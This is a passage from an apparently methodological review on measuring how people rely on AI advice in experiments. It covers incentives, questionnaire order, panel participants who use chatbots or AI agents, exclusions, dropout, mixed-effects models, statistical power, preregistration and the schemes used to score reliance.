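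Compared with fixed pay, the larger threat made people more likely to correct a wrong first answer after correct advice, and the smaller threat made them less likely to keep a correct first answer after wrong advice. Both effects were tiny. Haduong and Smith conclude that high stakes lead people to use AI advice more appropriately, but the evidence is weak. High stakes did not significantly change how often people resisted wrong advice, and people under threat were no more accurate than the others (49% against 48%). They changed their answers more often (16.3% of the time against 11.6%), so they may just have become more willing to switch. Only 85 people remained in this experiment after the researchers removed poor data, and about three quarters of submissions across the study were rejected.

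The design gave participants almost no chance to do better by trying harder. The classifier was 86% accurate on its test data, but Haduong and Smith chose reviews so that half of its predictions would be wrong. They did not reveal its accuracy or give feedback, and people's own judgements were no better than chance. A larger bonus cannot help someone who cannot tell right advice from wrong. Quoting the 86% figure would have badly misled participants about the task, so researchers should not quote a model's general accuracy after selecting items on which it fails.

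Measured reliance can also depend on which answers earn money. If only the final answer counts, people may rush the first one, knowing they can fix it later. They will then move further towards the advice, and the researchers will record this as reliance. Fu and Hanaki avoided the problem by paying for one answer drawn at random from all 60 that a student gave, half of them initial answers, so a careless guess on either attempt could reduce the payment. The payment started at 2,300 yen and fell by 0.3 yen times the square of the error in percentage points. An error of 10 points therefore cost 30 yen, and an error of 50 points cost 750 yen.

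Shaw and Nave also paid for correct answers, but they introduced feedback in the same experiment, so it is hard to know whether the payment or the feedback changed people's use of the chatbot.

### Practice, early errors and questionnaires

Practice trials can influence people as strongly as written instructions. Rastogi and colleagues chose 15 examples that taught workers the model was reliable. Haduong and Smith showed no advice in their two practice trials, so people learned the procedure without learning anything about the classifier. Fu and Hanaki gave people a quiz on the rules and then one practice round. If practice includes both advice and feedback, the advice should be about as accurate as in the main task, because otherwise practice misleads people as a false statement would.

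The first few real trials can have a similar effect. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, a chatbot that was always wrong persuaded 56% of the people who disagreed with it in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. For a chatbot that was always right, the share rose from 80% to 95%. Participants learned the right answer each time. In the second experiment, they did not, and the share persuaded showed no consistent change. An early error may therefore reduce reliance for the rest of a session, but mainly if people find out about it.

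Jones and colleagues varied the number of errors but not their position. To test position, researchers could give two groups the same advice, with the errors near the start for one group and near the end for the other, and compare how the groups respond to identical questions in between. Researchers who are not studying position can shuffle the questions separately for each participant so that no question always comes first. Fu and Hanaki put their articles in a random order but used that order for everyone. Their students became more accurate over the 30 rounds, perhaps because they were learning or because the later articles were easier.

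A questionnaire before the task can create demand effects, for example by asking whether AI or people are better at spotting machine-written text. A questionnaire after the task has the opposite problem, because people's experience of the advice may change what they say about it. Fu and Hanaki asked this question after the task in 2023 and 2024 and before it in 2025. The average weight of advice was:

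| Source of advice | Questionnaire after the task (2023–24) | Questionnaire before the task (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Other students | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Linguists | – | 0.55 |

The change reverses the conclusion about whether students give more weight to ChatGPT or to linguists. Students gave linguists less weight than the earlier groups had given ChatGPT, but more than the 2025 group gave ChatGPT. Fu and Hanaki acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of moving the questionnaire from the effect of the year. They think the year is the more likely explanation, noting that students reported using ChatGPT on 1.2 days a week in 2023, 2.1 in 2024 and 3.0 in 2025.

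That explanation is not very convincing, because reliance on ChatGPT followed a different path, rising between 2023 and 2024 and then falling. Reliance on advice from other students stayed steady, which suggests that the questionnaire did not make people more resistant to advice in general, but a question about AI might affect only how they treat AI advice. The differences could also be due to chance. The significance tests for them seem to count each of a student's 30 answers as independent evidence. Fu and Hanaki also report regressions that allow for repeated answers from the same person, and the margins of error in those regressions are wide enough that the fall from 0.59 to 0.51 could be accidental. Randomly giving half of the students in each session the questionnaire before the task, and the other half after it, would have separated its effect from that of the year.

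## Participants, exclusions and statistical analysis

Most online reliance experiments recruit from panels whose members take studies for small fees. Prolific, a widely used panel, had about 102,000 active members in the United States and 54,000 in the United Kingdom in 2026, according to *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). Researchers decide which members may take part, whose data to discard and how to analyse the rest, and each decision can change how much reliance a study finds.

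### Who takes part

Panel members tend to know both surveys and AI well. *Is That Clear?* (2026), an experiment on chatbots that ask clarifying questions, admitted only people who had completed at least 200 Prolific studies and had an approval rate above 99%. Of its 180 participants, all aged 48 or younger, 91 used AI tools every day and only seven used them rarely.

For *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that studies decision-making, recruited adults in August 2025 to represent the British and American populations. Of the 3,793 people analysed, 55% had never used a large language model and 39% were 55 or older. Results from daily users in their thirties may be a poor guide to how these people would treat a chatbot's advice.

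Most participants are also novices at the task, which is not a weakness when the study is about ordinary consumers. Mishra and colleagues required experience of buying or evaluating a used car and excluded dealers and appraisers, so their participants are a reasonable stand-in for private buyers. Novices who match faces may resemble a shop assistant checking a customer's age, but not a trained passport examiner. A difference in reliance between two displays is more likely to hold for experts than the overall rate of following advice, but it may also change because experts have more knowledge of their own to weigh against the advice.

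Many panel members have taken part in a large number of studies. Sehgal and colleagues examined the records of 408 people, who had made 712,930 submissions in just over three years, or about 1,750 each. Someone with that much practice may recognise a well-known puzzle or an attention check. Researchers who run a series of experiments can at least exclude people who took part in their earlier ones. Marcoccia and colleagues did this from their second experiment onwards, but still found 19 Prolific IDs that appeared more than once among 831 completed surveys. They kept only the first submission from each.

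### Participants who consult their own chatbot

If a participant secretly asks a chatbot for help, their initial answer no longer shows what they would have said without AI. When this happens in the no-advice arm, that arm also no longer measures what people can do alone.

Suppose 1,000 people each answer a two-option question and then see planted wrong advice. Without outside help, half would start with the right answer, and 40% of those would switch to the wrong one. But 100 of the 1,000 put the question to a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, and then ignore the planted advice. Of the 900 honest participants, 450 start out right and 180 of these switch. Of the other 100, 95 start out right and none switch. The measured switching rate is therefore 180 out of 545, or 33% instead of 40%. The cheaters are 10% of all participants but 17% of those who start out right and could be misled,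 because the chatbot's answers are nearly always right. The same behaviour in the no-advice arm would raise accuracy from 50% to 54.5%.

In the film experiments, the bias could have made AI look either less or more influential, depending on the outcome measured. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people checked other sources. If some people in the group without AI secretly asked a chatbot, fewer of them would have answered "I don't know", and the effect of AI access on declining to answer would look smaller than it is. But current chatbots can often answer most of those questions correctly, so these people would also have raised their group's accuracy, making the wrong advice look more harmful than it was. Outside help may also differ between groups. In BIT's experiment, the share of people who reported using a search engine or other outside help varied noticeably between groups,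 although some may have been counting the chatbot that BIT gave them.

The most direct evidence of how common this is comes from Sehgal and colleagues, who matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 regular users to their Prolific records. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of submissions. Of the 408 users, 68% had used it on a study at least once, but 21 people accounted for 64% of the cases. The rate could be higher, because three quarters of the users also used other AI services, whose histories the researchers did not have. The rate for the whole panel could also be lower, because everyone in this group used ChatGPT at least weekly.

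If 1% of the participants in the example cheated, the measured switching rate would be 39% instead of 40%, which hardly matters. But the 1% is an average over more than 127,000 studies of every kind. Help from ChatGPT was more common in longer and better-paid studies, and a quiz that pays for right answers gives people a reason to look them up.

Studies of written answers have found higher rates of suspected AI use. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports keystroke data from 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025. About 9% submitted text that they had pasted or could not have typed, and these participants scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people about drones and found signs of AI-written answers from under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical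 Turk. Both studies count people rather than submissions, which partly explains why their rates exceed 1%. Pasted text is only indirect evidence of AI use.

### Participants who are programs

Some participants may not be people. An AI agent can now read a survey in a web browser, choose answers and click through to the end. In a reliance experiment, the data would then include a language model's reaction to advice in place of a person's.

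Estimates of how often bots complete online surveys vary. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study led by Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific. The study flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies as probably not human, and 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. The flagged responses were poor, which suggests they came from old-fashioned scripts rather than modern chatbots. In a trial, Prolific's detector had caught all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. But Prolific funded the study, and Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, objects that outsiders cannot verify its claims because the company has not given them access to the detector.

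*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* is less reassuring. Across seven platforms, between 6% and 41% of participants failed tests for AI agents, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of those who failed may have been careless humans, since people are probably less attentive at home than with a researcher nearby. Both studies found large differences between platforms, so the choice of platform matters a great deal.

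Cost may soon stop limiting the use of AI agents to complete surveys. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine agents complete the same survey 40 times each. The most expensive agent cost $1.81 per survey, and three ran on the researchers' own computer for the price of electricity. Each agent failed at least one check, but no check reliably caught all nine. The checks included six honeypots, which are instructions hidden from people but visible to software that reads the page's code. One honeypot caught five of the agents every time and missed the other four, while the remaining honeypots caught almost nothing.

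Written answers separated the agents from people best, and the cheapest agents wrote the least human text. But Rilla and colleagues measured how far the average agent was from the average person, so their results don't show that a researcher can identify an agent from one survey. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) tested detection directly. Answers written entirely by AI were detectable, but surveys completed by an agent playing a particular person were hardly distinguishable from human ones. Combining four cues from all of a respondent's answers raised a standard accuracy score from 0.61 to 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

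### What researchers can do about it

Many reliance experiments ask people only to click on options, so most detectors of AI use have no text to analyse. Over half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or exact answers, but one of Prolific's optional detectors screens only open-ended text. It helps to ask for a short written answer as well, such as the reason for a final answer that Jones and colleagues requested. The survey page can also record pasting and switching to other tabs, but it cannot detect phone use.

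Even a good detector of AI use flags some participants who didn't use AI. Prolific gives a false-positive rate of 0.6% for its check of written answers, and says that 98.7% of the answers it flagged involved AI. The second percentage depends on how common AI use is. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers involve AI and the detector catches all ten. It will also flag about six of the other 990, so more than a third of the flagged answers will not involve AI. Prolific's figure of 98.7% can be right only if at least 31% of the answers in its test involved AI.

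The simplest precaution is to ask people not to use AI. Xu and Malkin found no sign of AI use among 50 Prolific members asked to avoid it. But fewer than five people in the comparison group of 50 had used it, so the difference could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues told participants not to use outside sources, then asked at the end whether they had, promising that the answer would not affect their payment. One of the 140 participants in the first experiment said yes, as did three of the 144 in the second, though some others probably used outside sources and did not admit it.

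Requiring participants to have a high approval rate does little to prevent AI use, because researchers rarely reject AI-assisted work. In the data from Sehgal and colleagues, researchers paid for 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 where the instructions had clearly banned AI and a payment decision was on record. A better safeguard is to collect baseline scores by giving the same questions to people in a supervised room. If the online no-advice group scores much higher than the supervised group, some of the online participants are probably getting help.

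### Exclusions can remove the effect

Researchers exclude participants who seem careless, because random clicking hides real effects. In a reliance experiment, this risks excluding people who accept advice without thinking, since they also look careless.

Kokje and colleagues, who studied the timing of advice on matching faces, added an attention check to every block of 40 pairs. It showed a man and a woman, with AI advice that they were the same person. They excluded anyone who failed two or more of these checks. This rule removes the people who rely most on the AI system, because someone who copied it on every trial would have failed every check, despite being right on 92.5% of the real pairs.

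There is a case for excluding participants who accept advice that a man and a woman are the same person. They have surely not looked at the faces, so their answers don't show how people weigh advice against what they see. But people also accept advice without looking in ordinary life, and a study of over-reliance should count them. Researchers could show the obvious pair once without advice and once with wrong advice. A wrong answer without advice would suggest that the person is ignoring the whole task. If the person answers wrongly only when given the wrong advice, that would suggest reliance on the AI system.

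The rule had little effect here, because the paper reports only two exclusions for failed checks across all three experiments, both in the second. If the remaining 77 people in that experiment accepted 28% of wrong advice, restoring two people who accepted all of it would raise the average to about 30%. On a panel where more people answer carelessly, the same rule could lower the measured acceptance of wrong advice by much more.

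Jones and colleagues placed their attention checks before any chatbot advice, so the advice could not have affected who failed. They mixed three very easy questions, such as how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", among the 30 initial questions. In the first experiment, they dropped 14 of 140 people for missing at least one of the easy questions, and two more for answering the initial questions in under five seconds on average. Early checks can't catch people who lose interest later. They also can't reliably catch people who cheat by using a chatbot, because chatbots pass them easily.

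Checks can also differ between arms. Mishra and colleagues gave participants a comprehension test before the main task and dropped the 12 who failed it twice. The test had an extra question for people who would see separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, which made it slightly harder for them to pass. With only 12 failures among 255 people, this can't have mattered much, but it would be safer to give everyone the same test before assigning them to an arm.

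### Dropping the fastest, and losing the impatient

Researchers often remove people who finish suspiciously fast. BIT removed the fastest 5% of each arm, 202 people in total. Its participants made decisions in scenarios designed to trigger well-known biases, with different kinds of access to a chatbot:

| Access to the chatbot | Median time | Finished the study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 min 59 s | 94% |
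| Optional | 7 min 20 s | 83% |
| Required before each answer | 9 min 49 s | 70% |
| Required, but it only asked questions to prompt reflection | 9 min 48 s | 65% |

Because the chatbot took time to reply, a single minimum time, such as four minutes, would have excluded people mostly from the group without it. Dropping the same share of the fastest people from each group avoids that. But while the fastest people without a chatbot were probably clicking without reading, the fastest people with one may also have included some who accepted its answer at a glance, which is the behaviour of interest. Timing people on a few questions before assigning them to groups would give a measure of haste that the chatbot could not affect.

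BIT checked whether its exclusions affected the results. In one scenario, a taxi driver takes the more reliable of two routes to the airport but gets stuck behind a truck, and the passenger misses a flight. Without the chatbot, this bad luck made people 32 percentage points more likely to choose the less reliable route next time. Requiring people to consult the chatbot reduced this effect by 22 points, or by 19 points when BIT restored the fastest participants and everyone who had answered this question but quit later.

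Dropout is a bigger problem than BIT's exclusions. Random assignment made the groups alike at the start, but 30% of the people who had to use the ordinary chatbot quit, compared with 6% of those who had no chatbot. The people who stayed were, on average, younger, less likely to have a job and more likely to have an above-median income than those who quit. They may also have been more patient or fonder of AI, but BIT could not check this.

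BIT used a method called Lee bounds to estimate how much dropouts could have affected the result. Suppose 100 people start in each of two groups. In the group without AI, 94 finish and 47 of them (50%) make the wrong choice. In the AI group, 70 finish and 21 (30%) make the wrong choice, so AI seems to reduce errors by 20 points. To allow for the extra dropouts in the AI group, the method removes 24 finishers from the group without AI and considers the two extreme cases. If all 24 had chosen wrongly, 23 of the remaining 70 did so (33%), and the benefit shrinks to three points. If all 24 had chosen correctly, 47 of the remaining 70 chose wrongly (67%), and the benefit grows to 37 points. The true effect on people who would finish in either group lies between these limits, provided that the chatbot did not keep anyone in the study who would otherwise have left.

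BIT reports that under worst-case assumptions about participants who dropped out, some of its effects could shrink substantially or reverse. Preventing dropout is better than correcting for it statistically. Researchers can give every arm a task of the same length, for example by making the no-advice arm wait as long as the chatbot takes to reply.

### A model with people and items in it

After exclusions, a researcher might have 4,000 trials from 200 people. These trials are not independent, because some people follow almost any advice and some items make almost any advice believable. Researchers usually fit a mixed-effects logistic regression, which estimates the effect of the experimental condition while allowing for differences between people and between items.

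Suppose one arm sees a standard display, another sees a new one, and everyone gets both right and wrong advice. A suitable model is:

log-odds(Yᵢⱼ = 1) = β₀ + β₁Aᵢ + β₂Wᵢⱼ + β₃AᵢWᵢⱼ + uᵢ + vⱼ

Here Yᵢⱼ is 1 if person *i* gives the advised answer on item *j*, and 0 otherwise. Aᵢ is 1 if the person is in the arm with the new display, and Wᵢⱼ is 1 if the advice is wrong. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability of following the advice divided by the probability of not following it. A probability of 70% gives odds of 2.33 and log-odds of 0.85. The model uses log-odds because they can take any value, so whatever the terms add up to, the predicted probability stays between 0% and 100%.

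| Term | What it stands for | Example | Resulting chance of following the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| β₀ | Right advice, standard display | 0.85 | 70% |
| β₁Aᵢ | Change due to the new display | +0.50 | 79% for right advice |
| β₂Wᵢⱼ | Change when the advice is wrong | −1.25 | 40% with the standard display |
| β₃AᵢWᵢⱼ | Further change when the display is new and the advice is wrong | −0.90 | 31% with the new display |
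| uᵢ | How readily this person follows advice | Differs by person | Higher or lower throughout |
| vⱼ | How readily people follow advice on this item | Differs by item | Higher or lower for everyone |

The percentages are for a typical person and a typical item, with *u* and *v* both zero. In this example, the new display makes people follow right advice more and wrong advice less. β₃ measures how much better they have become at telling the two apart. If it were zero, the new display would have made people follow all advice more.

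The last two terms are random effects. The model assumes that the values of *u* for different people come from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, and it estimates how widely they spread. It does the same for items. In the first face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues, where the model predicted whether answers were correct, the estimated variance was 1.82 for face pairs and 0.65 for people, so accuracy depended more on which faces a person saw than on who the person was.

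Mishra and colleagues used a similar model for the accuracy of judgements about used cars. In their baseline condition, accuracy was about 65% for a typical car. Their estimates imply 82% for a car one standard deviation easier than average and 42% for a car one standard deviation harder. Some of this spread arose because the advice was wrong for a quarter of the cars and the model had no term for whether the advice was right. Accuracy barely differed between participants, but they may still have differed in reliance, because following more advice raises accuracy when the advice is right and lowers it when the advice is wrong.

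The model above allows people and items to have different starting points, but assumes that the new display has the same effect on all of them. Researchers can add random slopes to let the effect vary too. Leaving them out when the effect does vary makes the result look more certain than it is. Small samples may contain too little data to fit even the simpler model. Jones and colleagues analysed 40 final conversations with a chatbot that had always been right, and it had persuaded all but about two people. With so few failures, the model could not estimate how much questions differed, so the researchers removed that term and reported doing so.

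### Why averaging over items can mislead

A simpler method is to calculate each person's average and compare the averages between conditions. This accounts for differences between people but treats the chosen items as if they were the only possible ones.

The used-car experiment shows how much this can matter. People rejected wrong advice 46.5% of the time when the system's readings of the photographs and the specifications conflicted, and 31.2% of the time when they agreed. Each of the 240 participants saw four pieces of wrong advice. If the 960 responses were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in a million experiments. But the wrong advice concerned only 16 cars, eight with conflicting readings and eight with matching ones. When Mishra and colleagues compared the cars instead, the p-value was 0.086, so chance would produce such a gap about one time in 12. A few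 unusually obvious errors among the eight conflicting cars could explain the gap. Averaging each person's answers first would not have revealed this problem, because everyone's average came from the same 16 cars.

Averages can also be biased if people in different arms see different items, since one arm may get easier ones. Marcoccia and colleagues did analyse averages, but everyone answered the same six film questions, so differences in difficulty could not favour either group. Their results are sound for those six questions, but six are too few to estimate how much questions vary, so whether the results hold for others is a matter of judgement. The fall in "I don't know" answers from 36% to 6% is so large that it probably does not depend on one or two unusual questions, but a smaller effect would be more doubtful.

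### How many people, and how many trials each

Repeated answers from the same person carry less information than the same number of answers from different people. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike a person's answers are as the share of the total variation in answers that comes from differences between people. If each person completes *m* trials, the design effect is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Dividing the total number of trials by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent trials.

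With 20 trials each and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. For comparing two arms, 4,000 trials from 200 people are therefore worth about 833 independent ones. Extra people help far more than extra trials:

| People | Trials each | Total trials | Design effect | Equivalent independent trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 2.8 | 714 |
| 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 4.8 | 833 |
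| 200 | 40 | 8,000 | 8.8 | 909 |
| 400 | 20 | 8,000 | 4.8 | 1,667 |
| 800 | 5 | 4,000 | 1.8 | 2,222 |

At this correlation, 200 people provide no more information than 1,000 independent trials would, however many trials each person completes. The formula understates the precision of comparisons between right and wrong advice within the same person, because that person's general readiness to follow advice affects their responses to both and largely cancels out.

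Far fewer trials can show over-reliance than the total suggests. If 25% of the advice is wrong, each person sees wrong advice in five of 20 trials. If people initially answer 60% of two-option questions correctly, the wrong advice will contradict them in three of those five. That leaves 600 trials in the whole experiment, equivalent to about 430 independent ones, or 215 in each of two arms. If people in one arm follow the wrong advice in 40% of these trials, the difference between arms must be at least about 13 percentage points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. About 750 people per arm would be needed to provide the 1,600 independent answers per arm required to detect a rise from 50% to 55%.

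Kokje and colleagues acknowledge that they may have had too few wrong-advice trials to show real differences. Mishra and colleagues calculated that they could reliably detect a 3.7-point difference in overall accuracy. Accuracy was 2.2 points higher when people saw the separate assessments, but this difference was not statistically significant. Mishra and colleagues rightly treat it as an uncertain estimate, not as proof that the display has no effect.

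### Testing the design by simulation

The formula for the design effect leaves out dropouts, the exact statistical model a researcher will use and differences between items, but a simulation can include them all. The researcher writes a program that simulates 200 people and 20 items, gives each a random tendency to follow advice, and generates answers in which the new display has a known effect. The program then applies the planned exclusions, fits the planned model and records whether the effect is statistically significant. After 1,000 repetitions, the share of significant results is the power, the chance that the real experiment would detect an effect of that size. If it is below 80% or so, the researcher changes the number of people, items or errors and runs the simulation again.

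A sample-size calculation depends on assumptions about how much people and items vary. Earlier studies can suggest these values, but published figures can be misapplied. For their first experiment, Kokje and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.43, which combines the variation due to people (about 11% of the total) and face pairs (32%). Putting 0.43 into the formula for repeated answers would therefore give a far larger number of participants than needed.

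The assumed effect size matters even more. Jones and colleagues simulated their first experiment using the effect from a pilot study, and concluded that 120 participants would be enough. Effects in small pilots are often exaggerated, because researchers are more likely to pursue the ones that look large. In the experiment, a chatbot that had been right half the time persuaded 80% of people on the final question, and one that had always been wrong persuaded 61%. Even this 19-point difference was not statistically significant. It is safer to simulate the smallest effect that would matter in practice.

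### Fixing the plan in advance

Researchers can analyse the data from a reliance experiment in many defensible ways. They can count switches as a share of all trials or only of those where the advice differed from the participant's first answer, exclude everyone who failed a check or only those who failed two, and test right and wrong advice together or separately. If they choose after seeing the results, they may pick the combination that gives a significant effect, perhaps without realising it. To guard against this, researchers can preregister the study by depositing a dated public record of their hypotheses, sample size, exclusion rules and statistical model before they collect or analyse the data.

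Preregistration also makes failed predictions visible. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that having AI advice would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to say "I don't know". They found no significant support for this in three experiments in a row, and they report each failure. Mishra and colleagues predicted that separate assessments would help most when the photographs and specifications conflicted, but the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Of their four hypotheses, only the prediction that explanations would improve accuracy was supported. Its p-value of 0.025 came from a one-sided test, which counts only effects in the predicted direction. An ordinary two-sided test would have given about 0.05, the usual threshold. The preregistration at least shows that they chose the more lenient test in advance.

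Even when predictions are registered in advance, testing many of them can produce significant results by chance. Jones and colleagues registered eight hypotheses for their first experiment and tested them in 22 comparisons. If there had been no real effects, about one comparison would have come out significant by chance. Several of their results were far too strong for chance to explain. Two weaker results, with p-values of 0.023 and 0.042, concerned whether the chatbot's track record changed the advantage of arguing for the truth. The second of these effects was in the opposite direction to the prediction.

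## Scoring right-or-wrong answers

To preregister an analysis, researchers have to choose a score, and the same answers can look good on one score and bad on another. Suppose an experiment has 1,000 trials with two-option questions, and participants answer both before and after they see the advice. The advice is right on 700 trials, and on those the initial answer is right 450 times and wrong 250 times. On the 300 trials with wrong advice, the initial answer is right 150 times and wrong 150 times. Participants switch on 150 of the 250 trials where right advice contradicts a wrong answer, and on 60 of the 150 where wrong advice contradicts a right one. They never change an answer that the advice supports.

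These invented figures are close to those of some real experiments. In *More Isn't Always Better*, people predicted things such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from simple models that were each right on exactly 35 of 50 cases. The researchers chose tasks that people working alone would get right 60–70% of the time.

### The eight kinds of trial

The initial answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis compare three schemes for labelling them. The traditional scheme considers only the advice and the final answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, also use the initial answer, and they label only the trials on which it differs from the advice. Federico Cabitza and colleagues, who proposed their scheme in the same year, give every combination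 a label of its own. This is how the schemes sort the 1,000 trials:

| Initial answer | Advice | Final answer | Trials | Traditional | Schemmer and colleagues | Cabitza and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 150 | Over-reliance | – | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | – | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 100 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
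| Wrong | Right | Right | 150 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 60 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 90 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | – | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 450 | Appropriate reliance | – | Beneficial reliance |

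Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten take the traditional view, ten follow Schemmer and colleagues, and two follow Cabitza and colleagues.

The number of trials classed as "over-reliance" depends on the scheme. It is 210 in the traditional scheme and 60 in the one by Schemmer and colleagues, who use the word as another name for incorrect AI reliance. Cabitza and colleagues use it whenever people give up their own answer for the AI system's, and call it "beneficial over-reliance" if the switch corrects a mistake. Their total is also 210, but 150 of those trials are successful corrections.

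*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Cabitza's group, also links most of the combinations to a bias that may encourage them. It associates giving up a right answer for wrong advice with automation bias, and keeping a wrong answer against right advice with self-anchoring bias. The answers alone can't show that a bias influenced someone, because a person might also give up a right answer when they are unsure and have good reason to think the AI system is usually right.

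Schemmer and colleagues leave out trials on which the advice agreed with the initial answer because nobody can tell whether the person then relied on the AI system or on themselves. They also see an ethical difference between advice that leads someone into a mistake and advice that matches a mistake the person has already made. But advice that confirms a mistake can still do harm. In the invented experiment it did so on up to 150 trials, since people would probably have corrected some of those answers on a second try without advice. The traditional scheme counts all 150 trials as over-reliance, and Schemmer and colleagues' scheme counts none. The number of trials on which the advice did harm is somewhere in between, and estimating it requires a no-advice arm.

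### What the common scores count

Researchers can calculate all of these scores from the same 1,000 trials:

| Score | What it measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial accuracy | Right answers before the advice | 600 of 1,000 | 60% |
| Final accuracy | Right answers after the advice | 690 of 1,000 | 69% |
| Accuracy of the AI system alone | Right advice | 700 of 1,000 | 70% |
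| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the advice | 810 of 1,000 | 81% |
| Switch fraction | Disagreement trials on which people changed to the advised answer | 210 of 400 | 52.5% |
| Accuracy on disagreement trials | Right final answers when the initial answer differed from the advice | 240 of 400 | 60% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Switches to right advice, out of all trials where it contradicted a wrong answer | 150 of 250 | 0.60 |
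| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right answers kept, out of all trials where wrong advice contradicted them | 90 of 150 | 0.60 |

Final accuracy is the most common score in the review by Raees and Papangelis, where 16 of the 22 studies report it. Here, advice raised accuracy by nine percentage points, but people would have scored just over one point higher by accepting all of it. Their reliance therefore isn't appropriate as Schemmer and colleagues define it, which requires people with AI advice to do better than both the people alone and the AI system alone. If they had chosen correctly on every disagreement trial, they would have got 85% right. That is the most they could have achieved by choosing between their own answer and the advice, because both were wrong on 150 trials.

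The agreement fraction can mislead, as in the example of Rome and New York, because 600 of these 810 final answers already matched the advice at the start. It is even more misleading when the advice is wrong. People's final answers agreed with wrong advice on 210 of 300 trials, so a researcher using the traditional scheme would report 70% over-reliance. But on 150 of those 210 trials, the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI system. Only the other 60 answers changed after the advice appeared, and people might have made some of those changes without it.

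Campagner and colleagues found a similar contrast among real experts. They analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four studies of medical diagnosis. Agreement with the AI system reached 81%, but in the study of MRI scans, the odds that a clinician would keep a wrong answer despite right advice were about seven times the odds of switching to that advice. In the invented experiment, where people switched on 150 such trials and refused on 100, the same ratio is 0.63.

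The switch fraction doesn't count answers that already matched the AI system's as switches, and researchers calculate it in two ways. Dividing the 210 switches by the 400 disagreement trials gives 52.5%. Dividing them by all 1,000 trials gives 21%, a figure that depends heavily on how often people initially agreed with the AI system. Neither version distinguishes switches that correct a mistake from switches that introduce one.

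Accuracy on disagreement trials takes account of whether the person or the advice was right, but people can score well on it without using any judgement. The participants got 60% of these trials right. If they had switched to the advice every time, they would have got 62.5% right, because the advice was right on 250 of the 400 trials.

### Willingness to follow and ability to tell

RAIR and RSR are more informative as a pair. An RAIR of 0.60 means that people followed right advice on 60% of the trials where it contradicted their wrong answer, while an RSR of 0.60 means that they followed wrong advice on 40% of the trials where it contradicted their right answer. The general level of these two percentages shows how willing people are to follow advice, and the gap between them shows how well people tell right advice from wrong. If RAIR and RSR add up to 1, people follow wrong advice as readily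 as right advice.

The nine-point gain in accuracy came partly from people's willingness to switch to the AI's answer and partly from their judgement about when to switch. If they had switched just as often, on 210 of the 400 disagreement trials, but had chosen those trials at random, they would have corrected about 131 mistakes and made about 79 new ones, and their final accuracy would have been about 65%. So roughly five points of the gain came from willingness and nearly four from judgement. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* separates the two in a similar way, using a rational decision-maker as the benchmark.

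The experiment that Schemmer and colleagues ran shows why researchers need both rates. They recruited 200 people on Prolific to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Each person judged 16 reviews, and the AI system's advice was wrong on half of them. Some people saw only the advice, while others also saw which words had influenced it:

| | RAIR (followed right advice) | RSR (resisted wrong advice) | Followed wrong advice |
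|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 28.1% |
| Advice with highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% | 30.6% |

People who saw only the advice showed almost no ability to tell right advice from wrong. They rejected 70.4% of the right advice that contradicted them, and their RSR of 71.9% means they rejected wrong advice about as often. Schemmer and colleagues, however, take that RSR as a sign that these people were good at recognising wrong advice.

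Highlighting the words seems to have improved people's judgement a little, but the evidence is weak. People followed right advice nine points more often and wrong advice two points more often. The first change was on the border of statistical significance and the second was well short of it. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the highlighting did more than make people follow advice in general, but supporting that conclusion requires a direct test of whether the nine-point increase is reliably larger than the two-point one. A rough calculation from the published results, treating the two changes as independent, gives a difference of seven points with a margin of error of about 12 either way.

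Researchers can use signal detection theory to turn the two rates into separate measures of how well people tell right advice from wrong and how willing they are to follow advice. The theory assumes that each piece of advice seems more or less believable to a person. Right advice seems more believable on average, but some wrong advice seems more believable than some right advice. The person follows any advice that seems believable enough. If they become less demanding, they will follow more advice of both kinds. They can follow more right advice without following more wrong advice only if they get better at telling the two apart.

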